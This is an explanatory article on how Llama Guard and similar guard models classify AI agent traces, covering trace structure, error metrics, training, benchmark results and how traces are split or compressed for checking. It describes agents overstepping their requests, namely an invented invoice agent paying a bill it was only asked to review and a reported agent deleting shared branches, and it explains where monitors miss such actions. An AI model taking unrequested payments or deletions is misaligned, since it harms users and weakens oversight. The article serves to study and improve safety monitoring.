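# Text-level safety classifiers on AI agent traces: how Llama Guard and similar models work and where they fail

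## What an agent trace is and what a safety classifier does with it

A text-level safety classifier is a program that reads text and labels it safe or unsafe. The best known is probably Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned for this task. Separate labelling models like it are called guard models. Developers built them for chat, where any harm is in what a person asks or what a system answers. Developers and researchers now also run them on the records of AI agents, which can open files, execute code, send messages and spend money on a user's behalf. In these records, the harm may be in what the agent did, even when the surrounding text is harmless.

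Researchers have only recently begun to test how well safety classifiers handle agent traces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *TraceSafe* that researchers had tested guard models thoroughly on written answers but hardly at all on runs with many tool calls. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares models on 7,232 single prompts, and the firm lists conversations with tool calls among the things future benchmarks should cover.

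### One agent run, item by item

People long used the word "agent" to mean different things. The software developer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions from other people before settling on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and a tool is any function the developer makes available to it, such as a file search or a payment service.

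The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format. The developer's application then runs the code and sends back the output, as OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains. In the loop described in *AgentArmor* (2025), the agent receives its prompts, writes a thought about what to do next (some agents skip or hide this), writes a tool call, and receives the tool's output, which is added to the text the model reads before its next step. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

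An agent trace is the ordered record of one agent run. An invented example, adapted from *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), is the trace of an agent in a company's accounts department. It opens with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In this prompt, the developer tells the model that it is an accounts assistant that helps staff with supplier invoices, and that it should be courteous and brief.

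Next come the tool schemas. A tool schema is the description of a tool that the agent receives: its name, its purpose and the parameters it takes. This agent has two tools, one that reads an invoice and one that pays a vendor. In simplified form the schema of the second is:

```json
{"name": "pay_vendor",
 "description": "Sends a payment to a registered vendor.",
 "parameters": {"vendor": "string", "amount": "number", "currency": "string"}}
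```

OpenAI's models receive these descriptions in the system message, so a schema is text like the rest of the trace, and a classifier can read it if the developer includes it in the classifier's input.

Then the user writes: "Could you please review invoice 4471 from Harlow Print and let me know if it's in order?" The agent calls the reading tool with the invoice number. The tool result gives the vendor, the sum of £1,240 and a note that the invoice matches the purchase order. So far the agent has done what the user wanted. Its next tool call is this:

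```json
{"name": "pay_vendor",
 "arguments": {"vendor": "Harlow Print", "amount": 1240.00, "currency": "GBP"}}
```

The application runs the call and returns a tool result with "status: completed" and a reference number. In its final message, the agent thanks the user, reports that invoice 4471 matches the purchase order, and says it has taken care of the payment.

The user asked for a review, and nobody authorised a payment, although the vendor and amount are correct and every message is polite. Perhaps the printer delivered half the order and the user meant to dispute the bill, or perhaps company rules require a second signature. To see the fault, a reader has to compare the word "review" in the request with the tool name in the last call, which is some distance away in the record. If the user had written "review and pay", the same call would have been fine.

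Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agent is trying to help but goes past what the user would approve.

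*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, a paper of October 2026, puts the loop into symbols. Let x be the user's task, aᵢ the agent's i-th action and oᵢ the observation that the environment returns. After t rounds the record is

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

and the agent draws its next action from a distribution that depends on the task and on everything so far, aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | x, τₜ). One pair (aᵢ, oᵢ) is a step, so the invoice run has two. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) the task stands outside τ. For judging safety a wider sense of "trace" is more useful, one that takes in the instructions and the tool schemas as well. The bare pairs of the invoice run would show an invoice read and an invoice paid, with no sign that the user had asked only for the reading.

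Even a complete trace can be wrong about the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight is booked, but the airline's database may hold no reservation. Likewise, "status: completed" in the invoice trace is text from the payment tool, and only the bank's ledger could confirm whether money moved.

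A text classifier has only the trace to work from, and how much of the harm it can read from the words varies by case. In a request to write a threatening letter, it can presumably read most of it. The invoice payment reveals much less, since no single message in it would look out of place in an ordinary working day.

### Blocking an action and measuring a stock of traces

People put safety classifiers to two uses, and the same error costs something different in each.

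Blocking happens during the run. The application holds back a proposed tool call while the classifier reads the call and the record up to that point, and executes the call only if the label is safe. In the invoice run, blocking could help only after the agent has written the payment call and before the money leaves. The classifier has to produce the label quickly, before the call's effects can be observed.

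Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a check of this type called auto mode. Its classifier is a general-purpose language model with a long prompt, not a guard model, and it replaces the user who would otherwise click "approve" before each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted, clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to catch than a correct payment that nobody asked for.

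People also run safety classifiers on stored traces to measure how often an agent does harm, or whether a new version does less harm than the old one. OpenAI's *Trace grading* guide describes a general tool for this, in which a developer writes a grader, applies it to a set of logged traces and compares the scores across runs. Anthropic similarly used a model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Among the sessions that an earlier filter had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, so these percentages are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

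When a classifier is used to block actions, each mistake affects a particular user, who might have their work stopped for no reason or lose money to a payment the classifier should have blocked. Individual mistakes matter less when the classifier is used for measurement, as long as they don't make the overall estimate too high or too low, so a classifier can be good enough for one use and poor for the other.

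The same classifier can score recorded traces and guard a live agent. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer screen. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and a candidate action, and returns "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". The paper tests the guard on recorded decisions and also live, where the agent receives each refusal with a short explanation and proposes another action. Whether recorded traces predict live performance depends on what happens after a refusal. *SafeMCP* (2026) argues that if a guard can only stop a run, scoring the log gives the same result as a live test, because a live intervention would cut the same trace short. If the agent gets feedback and tries again, the guard has to be tested live, because the log doesn't show what the agent would do next.

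### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent has produced 100 traces, and careful human reviewers have found 10 of them unsafe. A classifier or any other detector then checks the same 100 traces.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe traces | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Safe traces | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The unit here is the whole trace. *DreamGuard* (2026) follows the usual convention that a trace counts as flagged if the detector raises an alarm at any step. Jiao and Anderson likewise label a trace unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The common measures are all calculated from the four cells in the middle of the table. The last column below gives their values for a detector that always answers "safe" without reading the trace.

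| Measure | Definition | This detector | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | flagged unsafe traces ÷ all unsafe traces | 6/10 = 60% | 0% |
| Specificity | unflagged safe traces ÷ all safe traces | 81/90 = 90% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | flagged safe traces ÷ all safe traces | 9/90 = 10% | 0% |
| Precision | flagged unsafe traces ÷ all flagged traces | 6/15 = 40% | undefined |
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ all traces | 87/100 = 87% | 90% |
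| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and specificity | 75% | 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 48% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the F1 for "unsafe" and the F1 for "safe" | 70% | 47% |
| AUROC | share of unsafe–safe pairs in the right order, ties counting half | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Plain accuracy is misleading here because most traces are safe. The detector that always answers "safe" scores 90%, while the one that catches some unsafe traces scores 87%. Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe traces equal weight by averaging recall and specificity. The always-safe detector has a recall of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A detector that always answers "unsafe" also gets 50%, as does one that tosses a coin, on average. A score of 50% therefore means that the detector's labels carry no information about whether a trace is safe.

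Recall is calculated only from unsafe traces and specificity only from safe ones, so neither changes with the proportion of unsafe traces, provided the traces themselves are of the same kind. Precision depends on that proportion. If the same detector were run on 50 unsafe and 50 safe traces, it would flag 30 of the unsafe traces and 5 of the safe ones, and its precision would be 86% instead of 40%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would rise from 48% to 71%. Comparing F1 scores across test sets is therefore risky. Among the six sets of agent traces that Jiao and Anderson use, the share of unsafe traces ranges from 18% to 53%.

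Jiao and Anderson report macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one with "unsafe" as the class to find and one with "safe". A detector can't get a high macro-F1 by doing well on the larger class alone. However, the score of an uninformative detector depends on the mix of safe and unsafe examples. The always-safe detector gets 47% in the table above, so a macro-F1 in the forties may come from a detector that flags almost nothing.

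AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is for detectors that give a score rather than just a label. An operator has to choose a threshold above which such a detector flags a trace, and all the measures so far depend on that choice. AUROC doesn't, because it measures how often an unsafe trace scores higher than a safe one. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. With only two possible scores, flagged and unflagged, the unsafe trace scores higher in 6 × 81 = 486 pairs, lower in 4 × 9 = 36, and the same in the remaining 378. Counting each tie as half gives 675 out of 900, or 0.75. This equals the balanced accuracy, as it always does when a detector gives only two scores. A finer score can give a higher or lower AUROC. Jiao and Anderson also use a similar measure, rank accuracy, which makes the same comparison only within matched pairs of traces that differ in one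 chosen respect.

Moving the threshold either increases both recall and false alarms or reduces both. Artificial Analysis suggests favouring whichever error is less harmful for the product. A consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses, while a clinical tool may have to accept many false alarms. Anthropic's auto mode handles this trade-off in two stages. A fast first check has a false alarm rate of 8.5% on ordinary tool calls and misses 6.6% of real overeager actions. A slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flagged, which lowers the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the share of missed actions to 17%.

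That last figure is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 25%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous part of the action, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for it.

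## How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard checks a message against a written list of forbidden kinds of content. This is a narrower task than that of the classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode, which has to work out what a user permitted. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version, developed at Meta. The moderation tools of the time, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API, were designed for online content in general. Each enforced a fixed policy, and developers couldn't retrain it because they could reach it only over the internet. None of the tools treated a user's question and an AI system's answer as separate problems. Meta instead released a language model that takes both the policy and the conversation as input.

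### The prompt and its four parts

Llama Guard receives one block of text that opens with an instruction to check for unsafe content in the messages of either the user or the agent. ("Agent" here means the chat assistant, whether or not it has tools.) A developer can switch the same model from checking questions to checking answers by changing "user" to "agent" in that instruction.

The policy comes next, as a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what each one includes and excludes. Under "Violence and Hate", for instance, a message may discuss the subject but may not assist or encourage violence. The conversation follows, set off by plain-text markers. The last part specifies the output format. The first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and if it reads "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

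In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from the zoo. Llama Guard outputs "safe" when prompted to classify the user's message. When prompted to classify the agent's reply, it outputs "unsafe" and, on the next line, the code for criminal planning.

The current template, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, has the same four parts but has the model assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the agent, with earlier messages kept as context. The developer therefore has to leave the answer out to get a verdict on the user's message. A verdict on the answer requires both messages, because the same answer may be harmless after one question and harmful after another.

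A developer can check inputs, outputs or both. Checking inputs stops a bad request before the assistant replies, while checking outputs gives the assistant a chance to handle the request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced violations more than output checks did but also caused more refusals, according to the model card (documentation page) for the current version, *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

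Meta's template has only two roles, user and assistant, with no separate place for a system prompt, a tool schema or a tool result. A developer who wanted a verdict on the invoice run would have to put the invoice's contents under one of those roles or omit them.

### From the first token to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities. In Llama 2's vocabulary "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first token Llama Guard writes is the verdict. Inan and colleagues take the classifier's score from the probability of that token.

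They print no formula, but one follows from how language models compute probabilities. Let z_u be the logit of "unsafe", z_s the logit of "safe", and let v run over the whole vocabulary. Then

P(unsafe) = exp(z_u) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ).

A model fine-tuned to begin with one of two words gives almost no probability to any other. If the remaining terms are dropped, the score depends only on the difference between two logits:

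p ≈ exp(z_u) / (exp(z_u) + exp(z_s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_u − z_s))).

Suppose a message's logits are 14 for "safe" and 12 for "unsafe". The difference is −2, and the score is 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. If the logit for "unsafe" were 15 instead, the difference would be +1 and the score about 0.73. For Llama Guard 2, Meta used a threshold of 0.5, which is the same as choosing the more likely word. A developer who set the threshold at 0.1 would flag the message in both cases.

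The score is the probability that the model writes a certain word. Someone has to check the scores against labelled messages of the same kind before 0.12 can be read as a 12% chance that the message is harmful.

Llama Guard writes its verdict with no reasoning before it and the category codes after it. A developer who needs only the score can stop after one token, which keeps compute low. Because the codes come after the verdict, they can't have influenced the score, and they don't explain how the model arrived at "unsafe".

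To get a score for one category, the developer lists only that category in the prompt and reads the first token as before, so scoring fourteen categories takes fourteen runs.

### Training the model to follow the list

Inan and colleagues built the training data from chat conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, keeping only the first human message of each. Internal versions of Llama then wrote new replies, some complying and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, whose usual job is to provoke bad behaviour from models, labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and gave each a category.

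The final dataset had 13,997 prompts, each with one response. About half of the prompts were safe. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, 3,915 were about criminal planning and only 89 were about suicide and self-harm. The team randomly assigned three quarters of the data to training and the rest to testing. A quarter of 89 is about 22, so the published test results for self-harm prompts rest on very few cases.

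The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, on a single machine with eight GPUs for 500 steps, or roughly one pass over the training data. Sequences could be up to 4,096 tokens long, which is around 3,000 English words. This is plenty for one question and one answer, but the trace of an agent that has read a few web pages may be longer.

A model trained on a fixed list of six categories could memorise them and ignore the policy in its prompt, so the team altered the list from one training example to the next. For a message that violated the criminal planning category, they sometimes removed a random number of the other categories and kept the label "unsafe", and sometimes removed criminal planning itself and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering, so the third category might be criminal planning in one example and sexual content in another.

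After this training, "safe" means only that the message violates nothing on the list in the prompt. Llama Guard's training data included messages that human reviewers had found harmful but that were labeled "safe" because the relevant category was missing from the list.

Developers can write their own category lists. They can give only names and descriptions (zero-shot prompting) or add two to four examples per category (few-shot prompting). Inan and colleagues tested both on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at every level of recall and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and examples. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856.

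The gains are small, and both policies cover similar topics, such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The experiment is therefore evidence that Llama Guard can be moved from one content policy to another, but it provides little evidence about whether a new category would work if a developer added one, such as "payments the user did not ask for".

Fine-tuning Llama Guard on a new policy also helped. The experiment used ToxicChat, a collection of about 10,000 samples from real conversations between users and AI systems. Llama Guard fine-tuned on a fifth of the ToxicChat training data did about as well as plain Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on all of it.

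The other results from 2023 are mostly of historical interest. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's service. However, the labels followed Meta's policy, and OpenAI's service, which had no category for illegal weapons, scored 0.035 on Meta's weapons prompts. Llama Guard's lead was much smaller on ToxicChat, which neither company had trained on (0.626 against 0.588). GPT-4, when prompted to act as a moderator, caught 95% of Meta's unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for Llama Guard, but its precision was lower (72% against 88%).

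### Six categories, then eleven, then fourteen

| Version | Released | Starting model | Categories | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 | |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | hazards from a shared industry list |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | eight languages, search, code interpreters |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | 14 | one or more images alongside text |

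Starting with Llama Guard 2, Meta took its categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes shared benchmarks. Llama Guard 2 left out two of the consortium's 13 hazards, elections and defamation, because judging either requires current facts and a way to check them. Llama Guard 3 includes both, but its model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, says that these categories and intellectual property may require up-to-date knowledge. The card recommends more complex systems where these categories matter.

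To make Llama Guard 2 follow the policy text more closely, Meta had a larger model rewrite the policy for existing examples until the correct label flipped. A guard's score also depends on which policy it is tested against. On Llama Guard 2's test set, the original Llama Guard had an F1 of 67%, compared with 92% for Llama Guard 2. Meta attributes the older model's low score to the expansion from 6 to 11 categories.

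Meta created the fourteenth category, code interpreter abuse, itself. It covers attempts to overload a system, break out of the container that isolates a program, or gain privileges the program should not have. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* lists 13 categories for the smallest model in the family, so not every version includes code interpreter abuse.

Llama Guard 3 8B was also the first version for which Meta built training data on tool use, covering search and code interpreters. For search, Llama 3 answered prompts using results from the Brave search engine. For code interpreters, one model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and another model without safety training wrote the code. The false alarm rate was 17.4% for search and 12.5% for code, compared with 4.0% for ordinary English answers. In both cases, the harm is in an answer or a piece of code, and neither case covers whether the agent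 had permission to call the tool.

Llama Guard 4 has the same fourteenth category, but Meta's published results are averages over only the first 13. In English, the model caught 69% of unsafe answers, with a false alarm rate of 11% and an F1 of 61%. In seven other languages, it caught an average of 43% of unsafe answers.

The same table gives the improvement over Llama Guard 3, which puts the older model's recall at about 65% and its F1 at about 53% on this test. Meta had earlier reported 93% recall and 94% F1 for Llama Guard 3 on English answers, also using an in-house test. Meta does not explain the gap, but the newer figures give every category equal weight, and the test examples may be harder. A high score on a developer's own test set is weak evidence of how well a model will classify other text.

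In the model card, Meta also acknowledges that Llama Guard's common sense and coverage of the policy depend on the underlying model's training data, and that text written to manipulate language models may change its verdict. Meta refers developers to a separate classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, to address such manipulation.

It is unclear whether Meta still maintains Llama Guard. Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and still called it "our latest safeguard model" in its documentation in March 2026. Meta has since released Muse Spark, a proprietary model. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this worried developers who had built projects on the downloadable Llama models. Developers can keep running Llama Guard 4, but its categories and knowledge will become outdated if nobody updates it.

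### Guards from other developers

Other companies and research groups have released similar guards. Google's ShieldGemma has versions built on its Gemma 2 models, and the 2B version covers only four categories. WildGuard, a 7B model, detects whether the assistant refused, as well as whether prompts and responses are harmful. *WildGuard* reports improvements of up to 25.3% over earlier open moderation tools on refusal detection. A refusal label is useful because it distinguishes harmful requests the assistant refused from those it helped with. IBM's Granite Guardian lets developers define their own categories.

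Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". Developers can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims the best result on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks, but its average uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A developer running the model on unlabelled messages has to choose a mode without knowing which will do better.

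OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard differs most from Llama Guard. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes it as a pair of reasoning models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that classify text under a policy the developer supplies. A reasoning model generates its reasoning before its verdict, so the first token isn't the verdict and the simple score described above isn't available.

### How well they do on harmful content

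*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 English prompts. The prompts came from four public datasets, filtered to eight categories: violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. About 55% were unsafe.

The table below shows seven of the guards, including NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety. The last two columns are calculated from the published recall and precision.

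| Guard | Size | Categories | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 10 | 84% | 69% | 46% | 69% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 23 | 77% | 75% | 31% | 73% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 13 | 74% | 73% | 33% | 70% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | custom | 69% | 77% | 25% | 72% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 4 | 45% | 82% | 12% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 14 | 33% | 79% | 11% | 61% |
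| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | custom | 25% | 81% | 7% | 59% |
| Always "unsafe" | | | 100% | 55% | 100% | 50% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the 14 guards by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The 4B Qwen guard ranks first, with 83.97%, and the two largest models rank near the bottom. Size had no clear relationship with recall. But a detector that flags everything would have perfect recall, and the Qwen guard flagged almost half of the safe samples. Nemotron Safety and Granite Guardian have higher balanced accuracy than the Qwen guard.

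The Qwen guard's leading recall also depends on Harsh and colleagues counting the label "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the guard's recall would have been 46.75% and it would have ranked tenth.

The benchmark's labels are not very reliable. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, supplied 85% of the samples and all of the safe ones. Harsh and colleagues labelled these samples automatically, counting one as unsafe if its highest toxicity score from the Perspective API was above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 would have made 91% of the whole benchmark unsafe, while a cut-off of 0.7 would have made only about a quarter unsafe. Many apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between two automatic classifiers about borderline text. The order of the top five guards stayed the same at every cut-off, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual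 percentages.

Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent samples and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 19% of the harassment and 12% of the profanity. Harsh and colleagues suggest that it relies on keywords instead of meaning. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the model's 14 categories don't include profanity and cover only sexual harassment. The comparison therefore tested Llama Guard 4 partly on a policy it wasn't trained to enforce. That is a fair test for a developer who wants to block profanity, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model applies its own policy.

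The top five guards caught at least 99% of the 103 plainly harmful requests sampled from HarmBench, a set that tests whether models can be made to cause harm. Four of the five also caught all 154 samples from StrongREJECT, a similar set, while the Qwen guard caught 55%.

Llama Guard 4 also erred towards leaving text unflagged in two other comparisons from 2026. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts and on language models' written reasoning and final answers, and found that Llama Guard 4 had considerably higher precision than recall. In *Exstill* (2026), which includes two of the paper's own guards, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 66% on the WildGuardTest benchmark, compared with 80% for Qwen3Guard 4B. It also flagged 10.6% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, while Qwen3Guard flagged 82.2%.

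Results for the other guards are less consistent. ShieldGemma had the highest precision of the 14 guards compared by Harsh and colleagues, but in *TRACE* the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision. The 20B gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 7% of the safe samples in the larger comparison and 90.5% of the harmless prompts in *Exstill*. Its verdict depends on the policy it receives, so the two studies may in effect have tested different classifiers. Artificial Analysis notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models. A developer choosing a guard would learn more from testing it on a few hundred labelled examples of their own than from these rankings.

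### What the design takes for granted

All these tests concern text that is harmful to write or request. Llama Guard's design assumes that a reader can find the harm in the words. That assumption is reasonable for a threat or a recipe for a poison, where writing the text is itself the offence, but it doesn't hold for the payment call in the invoice run, whose wording is harmless.

The design also assumes that the harm fits a category in the prompt. Llama Guard 4's list includes financial crimes such as fraud and money laundering, but paying a real supplier the right amount doesn't fit that category. A category may also be narrower than its name suggests. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on violations of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Llama Guard 2, 3 (8B) and 4 all have a privacy category by default, but their average recall was 64%, 33% and 6%, respectively. Meta's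 privacy category covers answers that contain sensitive personal information, but a company can break the GDPR in other ways, such as by keeping records for too long.

A developer could write a new category for actions that go beyond the user's request. To apply it, Llama Guard would have to infer what the user had authorised and compare that with what the agent did. Inan and colleagues did not train it on any examples of this task.

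Finally, with the current template, Llama Guard classifies only the last message from the user or the agent and uses earlier messages as context. If the developer runs the check once, at the end of the invoice run, Llama Guard classifies the agent's polite report that it has taken care of the payment. The payment call itself is only context, and the money has already left the account.

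## Judging a message, a step or a whole trace

In the invoice run, a guard that labels the payment call instead of the closing report at least has the evidence it needs, if its input includes the user's request. A developer running a classifier on agent traces therefore has to choose which piece of the trace receives a label, called the unit of judgement. The developer also has to fit the trace into a chat format and decide what to do when it is too long.

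### What each unit can reveal

The smallest unit to label is a single message. Labelling messages one at a time works for detecting a threat but not for the invoice run, where no message looks wrong by itself.

A step also includes the result of the action, so the payment step shows that the payment tool reported success. It still doesn't show that the user asked only for a review. A classifier that blocks actions can't judge a full step, because it has to answer before the tool runs.

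A classifier can read more of a trace than it labels. For example, a developer can ask for a label on the payment call alone and supply everything before it as context, which in principle makes the fault visible. Researchers have trained some guards, such as TS-Guard, to label individual steps.

The largest unit is the whole trace, which also includes what happened after the action. If the agent had noticed its mistake and cancelled the payment a minute later, only the later steps would show it. However, a verdict on the whole trace comes too late to stop anything, and a single label doesn't show where the problem is. *ATBench* (2026), a test set of 1,000 agent traces, labels each trace safe or unsafe but doesn't label individual steps. A guard that flagged an unsafe trace because of a harmless step would still be scored as correct on that label.

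Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) argues for examining the full trace because an agent can finish a task correctly and still mishandle sensitive information along the way. It also points out that an agent that fails at its task may look safe only because it never got far enough to leak anything. The institute therefore recommends measuring capability and safety separately.

### Turning a trace into chat text

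Llama Guard's template has only two roles, so the developer has to put every other kind of text in the trace under one of them or leave it out.

| Item in the trace | Where it could go | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Before the user's first message, or nowhere | If omitted, the guard can't apply the developer's rules, such as a spending limit |
| Tool schemas | Before the user's first message, or nowhere | If omitted, the guard can't check what a tool does or which parameters it accepts |
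| Tool call | An agent message | The guard reads structured data where it would normally find an answer in prose |
| Tool result | A user message | Text from a file or web page looks like something the user typed |
| Tool result | An agent message | The agent appears to have written the file or web page |

The role assigned to a tool result matters most when the result contains text that reads like an instruction. If Harlow Print's invoice included the words "please pay on receipt", a developer who filed it under "user" would make the payment look as if the user had authorised it. Filing tool results under "agent" avoids this, but the most recent agent message may then be the payment tool's output, "status: completed", and the guard would label that instead of the agent's decision. A developer could put a label such as "output of the invoice tool" in front of the text, but Llama Guard would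 not have learned what such a label means from its original training data.

According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, its wrapper for Llama Guard accepts one string for the user and an optional second string for the assistant, but doesn't accept lists. To check a long trace in a single call, a developer would have to flatten dozens of messages into those two strings.

The wording of the instruction also affects the unit of judgement. In the first Llama Guard template, Meta asked for an assessment of the user or the agent "in the above conversation", which covers all the messages from that role. Meta changed this to "ONLY THE LAST" message in Llama Guard 2 and kept that wording in later versions. A single check at the end of the invoice run could in principle return "unsafe" because of the payment call under the old instruction, but it covers only the final report under the new one. However,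 the original model had little training for judging several messages together, since Inan and colleagues built its training data from single prompts with single responses.

A developer can get around the newer instruction by running the guard after every agent message, so that each message is the last one when it is checked. The invoice run needs three checks, one for each of its two tool calls and one for the final report. Each check covers the whole trace so far, so the amount of text to process grows quickly in longer runs. With 33 steps of about 400 tokens each, the guard processes 400 tokens in the first check, 800 in the second and 13,200 in the last. The total is about 224,000 tokens, or 17 times the length of the trace, unless the system can reuse earlier computation.

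### When the trace is too long

These figures are realistic. Traces in *ATBench* average about nine turns and 3,950 tokens, or roughly 440 tokens a turn. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected traces averaging 33 steps for the first version of *HINTBench*, a test set about agents that go wrong without an attacker. At 400 tokens a step, a 33-step trace has 13,200 tokens, over three times the length of the 4,096-token sequences on which Meta trained the original Llama Guard. At most ten of those steps would fit in 4,096 tokens, and fewer once the list of categories is included.

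The simplest remedy is truncation, or cutting off whatever doesn't fit. Suppose the invoice run had 33 steps, with the request to "review" at the start and the payment at the end. Keeping only the most recent 4,096 tokens would lose the request, and keeping only the earliest would lose the payment. A more sensible rule is to always keep the instructions and the user's messages, then fill the remaining space with recent steps. This would keep both the request and the payment, but it would fail if the important fact were in a tool result from step 12.

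With overlapping windows, the guard reads the whole trace in pieces. If each window holds ten steps and starts five steps after the previous one, six windows cover the 33 steps. Any two steps up to five places apart appear together in at least one window, but steps further apart may not. The request and the payment wouldn't appear together unless the developer copied the request into every window.

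*Prompt Guard*, another Meta classifier, looks for text written to manipulate a language model and reads only 512 tokens at a time. Its documentation recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. Splitting suits that task because a manipulative instruction is often short enough to fit in one segment. It suits the invoice run badly because neither half of the evidence is suspicious without the other.

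Newer guards accept much longer inputs. The software vendor PromptLayer lists a context window of 163,800 tokens for Llama Guard 4, enough for twelve traces of 13,200 tokens. Developers no longer have to shorten most traces. But a model that accepts a long text doesn't necessarily judge it well, and a few important words among thousands of harmless ones may have little influence on the verdict.

### Compressing the evidence

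A developer could also have a language model summarize the trace and then run the classifier on the summary, but the summary would drop details before anyone had judged whether they mattered. For example, "The agent reviewed and paid the invoice" accurately summarizes the invoice run but leaves out the fault.

Hong, Wang and colleagues' *TRACE* (2026), which shares only its name with the comparison of 18 guards, compresses the trace into numbers and keeps the original text as well. It works in two stages. In the first, a language model called the compressor receives the whole trace, converted to vectors E, followed by 16 extra positions, q₁ to q₁₆, whose input vectors it learned in training. Each of these positions can draw on any part of the trace. The model's internal state at the 16 positions is the compressed evidence:

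S = C([E; q₁, …, q₁₆]), keeping only the last 16 vectors.

In the second stage, another copy of the model, called the reader, processes the full original trace with S attached at the end. A final layer with weights w converts the reader's last internal state h into a probability that the trace is unsafe:

p = σ(w · h),

where σ is the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training uses one label per trace. It leaves the original weights of both models alone and adjusts the 16 query vectors, a small set of added weights in the compressor, and the final layer.

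Compression is meant to stop scattered evidence from getting lost among harmless text. It doesn't shorten the reader's input. For a trace of 13,200 tokens, the compressor processes the trace once, and the reader then receives the equivalent of 13,216 tokens. The method therefore doesn't help when a trace exceeds the model's limit.

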